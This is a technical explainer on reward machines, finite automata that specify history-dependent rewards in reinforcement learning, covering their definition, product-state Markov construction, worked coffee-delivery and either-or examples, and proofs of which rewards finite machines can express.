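# Reward machines: finite automata that specify rewards, and what they can express

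## What is a reward machine, and what problem does it solve?

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that specifies rewards in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns how to act from numerical rewards. The machine reads high-level events, such as "the agent has picked up coffee" or "the agent is at the office", and outputs the reward for each step. Its state changes as events occur, so the reward for a step can depend on what happened earlier. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea and a learning algorithm that uses it.

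Their running example is an office floor drawn as a grid. The agent moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west. It picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee station, delivers the coffee by stepping on the office cell, and breaks a decoration by stepping on it. Suppose the task is to fetch coffee and take it to the office without breaking a decoration. The step from the corridor into the office should earn a reward only if the agent has already collected coffee. An ordinary reward function assigns one fixed number to that step, so it cannot describe the task if the environment's state records only the agent's position.

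### Reinforcement learning in brief

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ above 0 and at most 1. At each step, the agent observes the current state s and takes an action a. The environment moves to the next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward r(s, a, s′). In the office, s is the agent's cell and a is a move north, south, east or west. The agent knows neither p nor r in advance and has to learn from experience.

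A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The measure of a policy is its expected discounted return, the average over possible futures of

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ the reward for the step after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth step contributes 0.9³ = 0.729, so faster deliveries earn more. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

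The Q-value q(s, a) of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Given the Q-values of an optimal policy, an agent can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates these values step by step. After each experience it applies the update

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

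where α, the learning rate, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. If s′ ends the episode, there is no future to add and the target is r alone. When the estimates sit in a table with one entry for each state and action, they lead to an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The update uses the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next. Q-learning can therefore learn about one way of acting from experience gathered while acting in another, a property known as off-policy learning.

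### Rewards that depend on the past

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A history-dependent, or non-Markovian, reward can differ for the same step depending on what happened before it. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte et al., 2019) defines such a reward as a function from the whole finite history of states and actions to a number. Its example is a reward given only after an agent has opened a freezer door, taken something out and closed the door again.

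Splitting the coffee task into separate Markov rewards does not help. If the agent received a reward of 1 each time it arrived at a coffee station or the office, it could keep collecting reward by stepping in and out of the office, without ever fetching coffee. A policy that depends only on the current cell also lacks memory, so it must use the same action probabilities in each corridor cell whether the agent is going to get coffee or bringing it back.

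What the state records determines whether a reward depends on history. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of rewarding an agent for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. This reward is non-Markovian if the state holds only current requests and deliveries, but adding a variable for outstanding requests makes it Markovian. The designer of the office grid could likewise add "carrying coffee" to the state.

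Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove had already considered this remedy in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). They observed that a sufficiently rich state can hold the relevant history, but that designing such a state by hand is often difficult. Their 1997 paper, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, mentions a reward for achieving a goal within k steps of a request, which requires the state to track how long ago the request came. They wrote the reward in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and used an algorithm to work out what the state had to contain. A reward machine addresses the same problem with an automaton.

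### The definition

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including an initial state and some accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and input symbol. It reads a sequence of symbols one at a time, with its current state as its only memory, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. A regular language is the set of all sequences that some finite automaton accepts. For example, the strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's form a regular language, which an automaton with two states can recognise.

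A reward machine has the same kind of states and transitions, but it outputs a reward at every step instead of a verdict at the end. The designer chooses a finite set P of events that can be true or false at a given step. The office has eight: coffee, mail, office, decoration, and four marked locations A, B, C and D. The machine's input at each step is a label, which is the set of events that are true at that step, for example {coffee}, or the empty set ∅ when the agent enters an unmarked cell. Eight events allow 2⁸ = 256 different labels. The labelling function L(s, a, s′) maps each environment step to its label.

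In a fuller treatment of the subject, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine by five components:

- U, a finite set of machine states;
- u₀, the initial state, which belongs to U;
- F, a finite set of terminal states, separate from U;
- δᵤ: U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F, the transition function, which gives the next machine state for each machine state and label;
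- δᵣ: U × 2ᴾ → ℝ, the reward output, which gives a number for each machine state and label.

Here 2ᴾ is the set of all labels. Suppose the machine is in state u and the agent's action a takes the environment from s to s′. The labelling function produces σ = L(s, a, s′), the agent receives the reward δᵣ(u, σ), and the machine moves to δᵤ(u, σ). The task ends when the machine reaches a terminal state. If F is empty, the task goes on indefinitely, as in a patrol.

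The labelling function is not part of the machine, so one machine can serve many floor plans if each has a labelling function that detects the same events. But according to *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), engineers typically have to build that function by hand for each environment, often with access to internal information that a camera image does not provide.

### The coffee task, step by step

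The reward machine for coffee delivery has two ordinary states and a terminal state t. In u₀ the agent still needs coffee. In u₁ it has coffee and needs to reach the office. A diagram of the machine would show circles for the states and arrows for the transitions, and each arrow would carry a logical condition and a reward. In words, the arrows are these:

| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next state | Reward |
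|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | coffee and no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | t | 0 |
| u₀ | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | office and no decoration | t | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | t | 0 |
| u₁ | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |

In each state, every label satisfies exactly one condition, so the machine always has one transition to take. With conditions, the designer also doesn't have to list all 256 labels for both states.

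Two short runs illustrate how the machine works. In run A, the agent crosses an empty cell, collects coffee, crosses another empty cell and enters the office. In run B, it enters the office first, then collects coffee, crosses an empty cell and steps on a decoration.

| Step | Run A: label | Machine state | Reward | Run B: label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | u₀ → u₀ | 0 | {office} | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
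| 2 | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | ∅ | u₁ → u₁ | 0 | ∅ | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | {office} | u₁ → t | 1 | {decoration} | u₁ → t | 0 |

The total reward is 1 in run A and 0 in run B. The agent enters the office in both runs, and the two entries could be the same move from the same corridor cell. Their rewards differ because the machine is in u₁ when the agent enters in run A and in u₀ when it enters in run B. The reward is therefore Markov again for an agent that observes both its cell s and the machine state u.

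The transitions determine which histories the machine distinguishes, but the designer still has to choose the reward for each. Here, breaking a decoration yields zero, so the agent loses only the delivery reward it might still have earned. If every route to the office crossed a decoration, the agent could never earn anything, and this machine would give it no reason to avoid breaking them. In *Lecture 2* of a course on reward machines, Alechina and Logan use a stricter version for the task of delivering both coffee and mail, in which stepping on a decoration yields a reward of minus infinity.

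### Simple and general forms

A simple reward machine outputs a number on each transition. The general form outputs a reward function in each machine state u. This function, δᵣ(u), takes the environment state s, the action a and the next state s′, and the agent receives the reward δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′). The reward can therefore depend on the details of the environment step as well as on the machine state.

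The general form is useful when rewards vary continuously. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested their methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. In one task, the robot runs back and forth between two points and receives a reward of 1000 for each completed lap. It also receives a small control penalty on every step, which grows with the square of the forces it applies to its joints and so discourages violent movements. A simple machine has finitely many states and labels, so it can give only finitely many rewards and cannot represent a penalty that varies continuously with the forces. A general machine can include the penalty as a formula in each state's reward function.

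These forms correspond to two standard types of automaton with output. A Mealy machine's output depends on its current state and the input symbol it has just read, while a Moore machine's depends only on its state. Apart from the terminal states, a simple reward machine is a Mealy machine whose outputs are numbers, and a general reward machine is a Moore machine whose outputs are reward functions. For any labelling function L, a simple machine can be rewritten as a general one whose reward function in state u computes the label L(s, a, s′) and returns the number that the simple machine gives for that label in u. Both machines then pass through the same states and give the same rewards. The simple form is still convenient for tasks that need only numbers, because a Mealy machine sometimes needs fewer states to produce the same rewards than a Moore machine that also outputs numbers.

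Papers define reward machines differently, which changes how a machine is drawn. In 2018 Toro Icarte and colleagues attached a reward function to each pair of old and new machine states, computed labels from the new environment state alone, and had no terminal states. Their coffee-delivery machine therefore had four states, including separate ones for "decoration broken" and "coffee delivered" that it could never leave. These two could not be merged, because delivery and breakage would then both lead from u₁ to the same state, and that one pair of states would need a reward of both 1 and 0.

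Parac and Ardon still attach rewards, in their case plain numbers, to pairs of states. Their machines may also have an accepting state, a rejecting state, or both. In the usual reading, given in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), the accepting state means success and the rejecting state means a failure from which the agent cannot recover. Others attach the reward to the combination of state and label. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), which uses reward machines to express traffic rules, does this and also lets the output depend on the environment step.

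### Why show the machine to the learner?

A programmer could produce the same rewards with a few lines of ordinary code and a variable that stores progress. *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (McIlraith, 2021) compares such code with the equivalent machine for the task of visiting A, B, C and D in order. The code keeps a counter that starts at 0 and rises by one as the agent reaches each of A, B and C in turn. When the agent then reaches D, the code gives a reward of 1 and resets the counter to 0. The machine has four states, one for each value of the counter, and gives no more information about the reward than the code does.

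A reward machine gives the agent access to the rule behind its rewards. Reinforcement learning normally treats the reward function as a black box, so the agent receives a number after each step but cannot see the rule that produced it. In the patrol task, this means a long series of zeros before the first reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues argued in 2018 that there is no need to hide the rule. It is reasonable to assume that an agent does not know how its environment behaves, but somebody has to program the rewards, even for a robot in the real world. The programmer already knows that coffee delivery has two stages and can share this with the agent. The agent can then break the task into parts, or use a single experience to learn about several machine states at once. It must still learn by acting where the coffee is and how to get there.

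This motive also separates reward machines from the work of the 1990s. Bacchus and colleagues had attached numerical values to temporal formulas and converted the result into an ordinary Markov decision process, but they were solving planning problems, in which the model of the environment is available from the start. Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted to reduce the experience a learner needs when it has no such model. Their argument applies most directly to rewards written as explicit rules. A neural reward model learned from human ratings contains no counter to expose, so a designer who wanted a reward machine for that task would first have to find one that fits.

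## Why does the reward become Markov once the machine's state is added?

The reward from a reward machine depends on the past only through the machine state u. An agent that observes both u and the environment state s therefore knows everything about the past that affects its next reward. The pair (s, u), called the product state, can serve as the state of an ordinary Markov decision process.

### Building the product process

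Toro Icarte and colleagues build this process from the environment and the machine. Its states are all the pairs (s, u), and its actions and discount factor are those of the environment. Suppose the agent takes action a in (s, u). The environment moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), exactly as before. The machine then reads the label L(s, a, s′) and moves to its next state. The transition probabilities of the product process are therefore

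p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The machine adds no randomness, because each s′ comes with exactly one u′. The reward for the step is the one the machine gives in state u. Once the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there and all later rewards are zero.

In the coffee task, suppose that the floor is slippery. From a corridor cell c next to the office, a move towards the office succeeds with probability 0.9 and leaves the agent in c with probability 0.1. The product process then contains these transitions for that one move:

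| Product state | Next product state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c, u₀) | (office, u₀) | 0.9 | 0 |
| (c, u₀) | (c, u₀) | 0.1 | 0 |
| (c, u₁) | (office, t) | 0.9 | 1 |
| (c, u₁) | (c, u₁) | 0.1 | 0 |

The agent makes the same physical move in all four rows. If the state were only the cell, entering the office from c would need two different rewards. In the product process, these rewards belong to different states, so an ordinary reward function can specify both.

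### Why the returns are equal

A policy for the product process gives the probability π(a | s, u) of taking action a in each pair (s, u). The same policy can control an agent in the original environment while the machine runs in parallel, and the policy's expected return is the same in both cases.

To see why, take any run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. The machine is deterministic, so this run fixes the whole sequence of machine states u₀, u₁, u₂ and corresponds to exactly one run of the product process. In the original description, the probability of the first n steps from s₀ is the product of the factors

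π(aₜ | sₜ, uₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

for t = 0 to n − 1. The product process has the same factors, since p′ equals p whenever the machine state changes as δᵤ prescribes. The rewards also match at every step. Corresponding runs thus have equal probabilities and equal discounted returns, and the averages over all runs must be equal too.

The agent therefore needs no memory beyond u to act optimally. In a finite Markov decision process with a discount factor below 1, some policy that depends only on the current state is at least as good as any policy that uses the full history. The product process is a decision process of this kind, and its current state is (s, u).

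Putting the entire history into the state would also make any history-dependent reward Markov, but no state would ever repeat, so the agent could not learn from returning to one. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a bounded agent may be unable to compute a reward defined on full histories, because in general this requires complete memory. A reward machine groups histories instead. Every history in which the agent has collected coffee, not yet delivered it and broken nothing leads to u₁, however long the agent wandered beforehand.

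Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) likewise required corresponding histories to have the same probabilities and rewards when they expanded the state. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006) expanded the state during the planner's search, so the planner had to build only the expanded states it reached. Both groups derived the extra part of the state from temporal logic formulas, whereas the designer of a reward machine can write it down directly.

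### Learning on the product state

Since the product process is an ordinary Markov decision process, standard algorithms need no modification. Q-learning uses its usual update with (s, u) in place of s, and stores one table entry for each combination of s, u and a. It still leads to an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every pair (s, u) that it can reach. In the coffee task, the agent must explore the corridor many times both with and without coffee.

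*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* also lists DDPG, a neural-network method for continuous actions, among the algorithms that work with reward machines. But the product state does not give an algorithm guarantees it lacked before. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that deep Q-networks, which replace Q-learning's table with a neural network, lose its guarantee even when the reward is Markov from the start.

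### An either-or task

Adding "carrying coffee" to the state could repair the coffee task, but a Markov reward can fail even when the state describes the environment completely. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example in which this happens. The paper examines which tasks a designer can convey to an agent through Markov rewards alone.

An environment has two states, x and y, and alternates between them whatever the agent does. The agent starts in x and chooses action 1 or 2 at every step. The four deterministic policies that depend only on the environment state are π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁ and π₂₂, where the first subscript is the action taken in x and the second is the action taken in y. The task is to choose different actions in the two states, so π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable, and π₁₁ and π₂₂ are not.

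Because the next state is always known, a Markov reward here amounts to four numbers: r(x, 1), r(x, 2), r(y, 1) and r(y, 2). The agent visits x at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and y at the steps between. The return of the policy that takes i in x and j in y is therefore

Vᵢⱼ = [ r(x, i) + γ r(y, j) ] / (1 − γ²).

Suppose that both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones. Then V₁₂ > V₁₁ and V₂₁ > V₂₂, and adding the two inequalities gives

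V₁₂ + V₂₁ > V₁₁ + V₂₂.

But both sides are equal to

[ r(x, 1) + r(x, 2) + γ r(y, 1) + γ r(y, 2) ] / (1 − γ²),

since each sum contains each of the four rewards once. No number can be greater than itself, so no such Markov reward exists. The argument does not assume that the two acceptable policies earn the same amount. Abel and colleagues gave a different proof, in words: a Markov reward cannot make the best action in one state depend on the action chosen in the other, so if π₁₂ and π₂₁ are both optimal then π₁₁ and π₂₂ are optimal as well. They also showed that changing the discount factor or the environment's transitions does not help.

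A reward machine for this task needs three states and one event, "the agent chose action 1". The labelling function can detect this event because it receives the action as well as the environment states. The machine remembers the action taken in x, compares it with the action taken in y, and then starts again:

| Machine state | Action | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | 1 | u₁ | 0 |
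| u₀ | 2 | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ | 1 | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | 2 | u₀ | 1 |
| u₂ | 1 | u₀ | 1 |
| u₂ | 2 | u₀ | 0 |

Under π₁₂ or π₂₁ the agent receives 0 in x and 1 in y, over and over. With γ = 0.9 its return is

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.9 / 0.19 ≈ 4.74.

Under π₁₁ or π₂₂ the two actions always match, and the return is 0.

The agent can reach three product states: (x, u₀), (y, u₁) and (y, u₂). In (x, u₀) both actions have an optimal Q-value of 4.74, since either can begin a successful pair. In (y, u₁), action 2 has a value of 5.26 and action 1 a value of 4.26. In (y, u₂) these values are reversed. A learner that saw only y would have to treat these last two states as one. If it explored by choosing at random, each action in y would earn a reward half the time, so the learner would have no reason to prefer either.

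Seeing u also makes new policies available. The agent could vary its choice in x from one round to the next and always do the opposite in y, which also earns 4.74. This machine does not require the agent to settle on one of the two original policies, even if the designer wants it to.

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences over histories exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the usual axioms of expected utility. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, implies that the value of a step followed by a history is the reward for the step plus a discounted value for the history. The first step can therefore shrink the difference in value between two continuations, but it can't reverse their order. The either-or task requires a reversal, because action 2 in y is the better continuation after action 1 in x and the worse one after action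 2 in x. So without the machine's state, no Markov reward can represent the task.

Tasks of this sort also occur outside artificial examples. Abel and colleagues mention a grid in which the agent may move in any direction, as long as it always moves in the same one. They also tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each setting, using small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

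Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that reward machines can express every policy ordering that Markov rewards can. Their proof uses a machine with a single state, which applies the same reward function at every step. Reward machines still cannot express some policy orderings, even when the agent sees the product state.

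### What the result depends on

The agent has to see u. It can run a copy of the machine, look up the next state after each label, and pass that state to its policy together with s. The agent can follow the policies π₁₂ and π₂₁ without u, but a learner needs u to find out that they are good. In coffee delivery, the agent also needs u to act well.

The labels also have to be correct. Suppose a detector sometimes misses the coffee. If the reward and the agent's copy of the machine both use the faulty label, and the chance of a miss depends only on the current step, the reward is still Markov on the product state, but the task is slightly different because some real deliveries earn nothing. It is worse if the reward follows the true events while the agent relies on the detector. The agent's copy may then be in u₀ while the machine generating the reward is in u₁, and the pair the agent sees no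 longer determines its reward.

Adding the machine's state makes the Q-table larger. A floor with 100 cells and four actions needs 400 Q-values. With the two non-terminal states of the coffee machine it needs up to 800, and a task with 50 machine states would need up to 20,000. Unless the agent can share experience between machine states, it has to learn the Q-values for each state separately.

The argument also assumes that s is a Markov state of the environment. A reward machine tracks what matters for reward, so if the agent cannot see a wall, a hidden object or anything else that affects where its actions lead, it may need more memory for that.

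### Machine state and learned memory

An agent without a reward machine could try to learn what to remember, usually with a recurrent neural network. The network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next, and training adjusts how it updates and uses that list. In principle it can learn to store the machine state, but recent experiments show that training with a reward signal is often not enough to achieve this.

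In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested this with finite automata whose states were hidden from the agent. In each episode, a sequence of symbols moved the automaton from state to state. The agent chose about half of the symbols, and the environment drew the rest at random. The agent saw every symbol and received a reward of 1 at the end if the automaton was in an accepting state. Anyone with the transition table could work out the current state exactly, as an agent with a reward machine does.

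In one group of tasks the symbols spell a binary number, and the automaton accepts if the number is divisible by k. Allchin trained a recurrent network on reward alone, and trained another that also had to predict the true automaton state. Scores are success rates divided by the best achievable rate:

| k | Score with reward alone | Change when the network also learns to predict the state |
|---|---|---|
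| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 |

The network was large enough for all of these tasks, since it could learn to identify the state perfectly from correct answers, but reward alone gave it too little guidance. The experiment shows that knowledge of the state matters more as the automaton grows. It does not measure what an agent would gain by receiving the state as an input, because the second network still had to carry the state in its own memory.

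Allchin then tested 153 randomly generated automata. In 103 of them, no symbol leads two different states to the same next state, so the agent can never safely forget. A simple classifier could not adequately recover the state from the trained network for 86 of these 103, compared with 20 of the other 50. The coffee machine is of the second, easier kind, because breaking a decoration leads from both u₀ and u₁ to t. So are seven automata that Allchin extracted from records of real workflows, such as loan applications and building permits. The agents learned all seven.

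Other training methods can do better. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), the system includes a predictor with its own memory. A linear classifier recovered the automaton state from that memory with about 99.6% accuracy on each of two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot.

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (August 2026), Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen studied learned memory in partially observable environments, using the idea of a perfect reward machine. A machine is perfect if the current observation, the machine state and the action predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history would. The observation and machine state together are then Markov. The perfect machine appears only in their theory, and none of their agents received the machine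 state. Their experiments compared five recurrent architectures and a control without memory, each with no exploration bonus and with two kinds of bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, using ten training runs per combination.

In one environment, the agent must follow an invisible path to a visible goal. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so remembering the path helps. A reward machine with one state reproduces the reward, because it only has to give 1 at the goal. That state never changes and so doesn't record the path. An agent that received it would have no more information than the control without memory, which succeeded in 6% of test episodes. The five recurrent networks succeeded in 14% to 20% without a bonus, and the best of them reached 63% with one of the bonuses.

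In another environment, the agent sees an object near the start and must later choose the matching object at a junction. Without a bonus, three of the five networks stayed at chance, about 50%. With the same bonus, they reached 91% to 98%. The agents had to learn to look for the object and to use what they had stored. Storing it was not the main difficulty, because a classifier could identify the object even from the memory of untrained networks.

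In the last environment, the agent sees ten symbols from an alphabet of four and has to repeat them in reverse order. Two of the networks did this in about 90% of episodes without a bonus, one in about a third, and the other two almost never. Malegaonkar and colleagues proved that any reward machine that gives the right expected returns must be in a different state for each of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences when the repetition begins. Such a machine would make the task Markov, but a Q-table over its states would be enormous, while a small recurrent network can learn the task fairly well.

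## Which reward functions can a finite machine express?

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history. Automata theory shows exactly which rewards this limit rules out.

A label history is a finite sequence w = σ₁σ₂…σₙ of labels from a finite set, such as the 256 labels in the office. A reward on label histories is a function R that gives every non-empty history a number, the reward for its last step. In the coffee task, for example, R is 1 for the history {coffee}{office} and 0 for the history {office}. A simple reward machine expresses R if it outputs R(w) on the last step of every non-empty history w. As before, all rewards after a terminal state count as zero.

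### The exact condition

A simple reward machine can express R if and only if

- R takes finitely many values, and
- for each value c, the histories w with R(w) = c form a regular language.

To prove the "only if" part, suppose a machine expresses R. Its reward table has one entry for each state and label, so the machine can output only finitely many different rewards. To recognise the histories that earn a given reward c, we can add one bit to the machine state, which is 1 if the latest reward was c and 0 otherwise. On label σ, the pair (u, b) moves to (δᵤ(u, σ), 1) if δᵣ(u, σ) = c, and to (δᵤ(u, σ), 0) if not. These pairs are the states of a finite automaton, which accepts exactly the histories whose last reward is c if its accepting states are the pairs with bit 1.

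For the "if" part, let the values be c₁, …, cₖ, and let A₁, …, Aₖ be automata that recognise the corresponding languages. The reward machine runs all of them side by side on the same labels, and its state is the list of their current states. Every non-empty history has exactly one value, so after each label exactly one automaton is in an accepting state, and the machine outputs that automaton's value. The old list and the new label determine the new list, so the output depends only on machine state and label, as the definition requires.

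A reward function can fail either condition. If the nth visit to A earns n, the function takes infinitely many values. If a step earns 1 whenever the agent has collected equal numbers of coffees and letters, and 0 otherwise, the function takes only two values, but the histories that earn 1 do not form a regular language, as a later section proves.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes reward machines as equivalent in expressive power to regular expressions, the standard notation for regular languages, and less expressive than logics over infinite sequences. A regular expression only separates matching histories from non-matching ones, whereas a reward machine can assign a different number to the histories in each of several regular languages. The condition also requires that the history determine the reward exactly. *Reinforcement Learning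 with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that a machine that outputs fixed numbers cannot reproduce a noisy reward.

### The smallest machine

An equivalent test compares histories by the rewards that can follow them. Two histories w and v are equivalent if R(wz) = R(vz) for every non-empty continuation z, meaning that any continuation earns the same rewards after w as after v. A simple reward machine can express R if and only if this relation divides all histories into finitely many classes, and the smallest such machine has one state for each class.

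If w and v take a machine to the same state, every continuation yields the same rewards after w as after v, so w and v are equivalent. A machine therefore needs at least as many states as there are equivalence classes.

For the other direction, suppose that there are finitely many classes, and write [w] for the class of w. Build a machine whose states are the classes, starting in the class of the empty history, with

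δᵤ([w], σ) = [wσ] and δᵣ([w], σ) = R(wσ).

The machine is well defined because its outputs and transitions do not depend on which history represents a class. If w and v are equivalent, then R(wσ) = R(vσ), because σ is a continuation. The histories wσ and vσ are also equivalent, because extending them by any z is the same as extending w and v by σz. The machine therefore outputs R(w) on the last step of every history w.

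The coffee task has three classes: the agent still needs coffee, it has coffee, or the task is over. The continuation {office} earns 1 after {coffee} and 0 after the empty history or {decoration}. The continuation {coffee}{office} distinguishes the empty history from {decoration}, because it earns 1 after the empty history and 0 after {decoration}. A machine therefore needs at least three states, counting the terminal state t, to give these rewards. In the reverse-repetition task that Malegaonkar and colleagues studied, any two different ten-symbol sequences have a continuation that succeeds after only one of them, which is why the machine needs about a million states.

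This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, adapted to rewards. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) gives the version for languages, in which the classes are the states of the smallest automaton. That version also compares histories with nothing added to them, because an automaton must accept or reject the history it has just read. A reward machine has already output the reward for the last step, so only later rewards matter, and the machine can be smaller than the corresponding automaton.

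A designer can shrink an existing machine without listing any histories. *On the Finiteness Problem for Automaton (Semi)groups* (2011) describes the procedure for Mealy machines. It first puts two states in the same group if they give the same output for every label. It then splits any group in which some label leads two states to different groups, and repeats this step until no group splits. After removing any states the machine can never reach, the designer merges each remaining group into one state. In the either-or task of the previous section, all three states already differ in their immediate rewards, so that machine cannot shrink.

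### The general form

For a general machine, the condition applies to reward functions instead of numbers. The history before each step must determine which of finitely many reward functions is used, and the label histories that lead to each function must form a regular language. The proof is almost the same but doesn't need the extra bit, because the current state alone determines the function.

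A general reward machine can give infinitely many different rewards, as with HalfCheetah's control penalty. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, the designer can give every step (s, a, s′) its own label, which lets a simple reward machine express everything a general one can.

Toro Icarte and colleagues list three properties of the general form:

1. A machine with one state can express any Markov reward.
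2. A machine can express a history-dependent reward if the reward distinguishes only between histories that match different members of a finite set of regular expressions over steps (s, a, s′).
3. A machine cannot express a reward that distinguishes between histories by a property that no regular expression captures, "such as counting how many times a state has been reached".

The first is the one-state construction from the previous section. The other two match the "if" and "only if" parts of the proof. Their regular expressions are written over whole steps, whereas the machine reads labels, so the labels must contain the relevant information. If no event marks a visit to A, two histories with different numbers of visits can have identical labels, and any given machine will then be in the same state after both.

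### Building blocks

Regular expressions use three operations to combine conditions on single labels. The expression ρ₁; ρ₂ means ρ₁ followed by ρ₂, ρ₁ + ρ₂ means either of the two, and ρ* means ρ repeated zero or more times. A machine represents a sequence as a chain of states, a choice as several arrows, and a repetition as an arrow back to an earlier state.

The machines below start in u₀ and end in t. Labels not listed in the table leave the state unchanged, and rewards not listed are 0. Each cell in the office has at most one mark, so at most one event occurs per step.

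| Task | Transitions |
|---|---|
| A, then B | u₀ to u₁ on A; u₁ to t on B, reward 1 |
| Coffee or mail, then the office | u₀ to u₁ on coffee or mail; u₁ to t on office, reward 1 |
| A, then B, over and over | u₀ to u₁ on A; u₁ to u₀ on B, reward 1 |
| Coffee and mail in any order, then the office | u₀ to u₁ on coffee; u₀ to u₂ on mail; u₁ to u₃ on mail; u₂ to u₃ on coffee; u₃ to t on office, reward 1 |
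| A, then B, without breaking a decoration | as in the first row, plus u₀ to t and u₁ to t on decoration |
| The office with exactly three coffees | u₀ to u₁, u₁ to u₂ and u₂ to u₃ on coffee; u₃ to t on office, reward 1; u₃ to t on coffee |
| The office after an even number of visits to A | u₀ to u₁ on A; u₁ to u₀ on A; u₀ to t on office, reward 1 |

In the coffee-or-mail task, both choices lead to u₁ because they earn the same reward later. If a mail delivery earned 2 instead of 1, the histories {coffee} and {mail} would no longer be equivalent, and the machine would need a separate state for each.

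The any-order machine lets the agent fetch whichever item is closer first. A sketch, an earlier way of describing tasks, lists subgoals in one fixed order. Toro Icarte and colleagues turned ten sketches for a Minecraft-like grid into reward machines and removed the unnecessary orderings. To make a bridge, for instance, the agent needs iron and wood before it uses the factory, but it can collect them in either order. The agent can also interleave whole sequences. In another of their environments, it has to touch a red ball and then a green one, and also a blue ball and then a cyan one. Each sequence has three stages (nothing touched, first ball touched, finished), so the combined machine has 3 × 3 = 9 states, including the final one.

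A safety condition adds an arrow to t from every state in which a violation is still possible. Some tasks in the same environment use such arrows to enforce a strict order, where touching a ball of any other colour is a failure.

One machine can also filter another's input. *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi, 2024) adds a clock, a machine that outputs 1 or 0 at each step, and lets the reward machine read a label only when the clock outputs 1. A two-state clock can let through every second label, so the designer of the reward machine can ignore the rest. The two machines can be merged into one ordinary reward machine, each of whose states pairs a clock state with a state of the original reward machine. The clock state updates at every step, and the other state updates only when the clock outputs 1.

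### Counting with finitely many states

The machine for exactly three coffees is consistent with the third property because it only has to count up to a limit. After a fourth coffee the task has failed, and further coffees make no difference. A machine can likewise reward the tenth visit to A, or every visit after the tenth, with one state for each count up to the limit. The machine for an even number of visits can handle any number of visits with only two states, because it keeps only the remainder after division by two. The same method works for any fixed divisor.

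A finite machine can't keep an exact count that may grow without limit, so it can't express rewards that depend on such a count. Toro Icarte and colleagues mean this kind of counting when they call counting inexpressible, and Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) use the word in the same way in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of collecting and delivering an arbitrary number of parcels, and adds a stack to the machine to handle such tasks.

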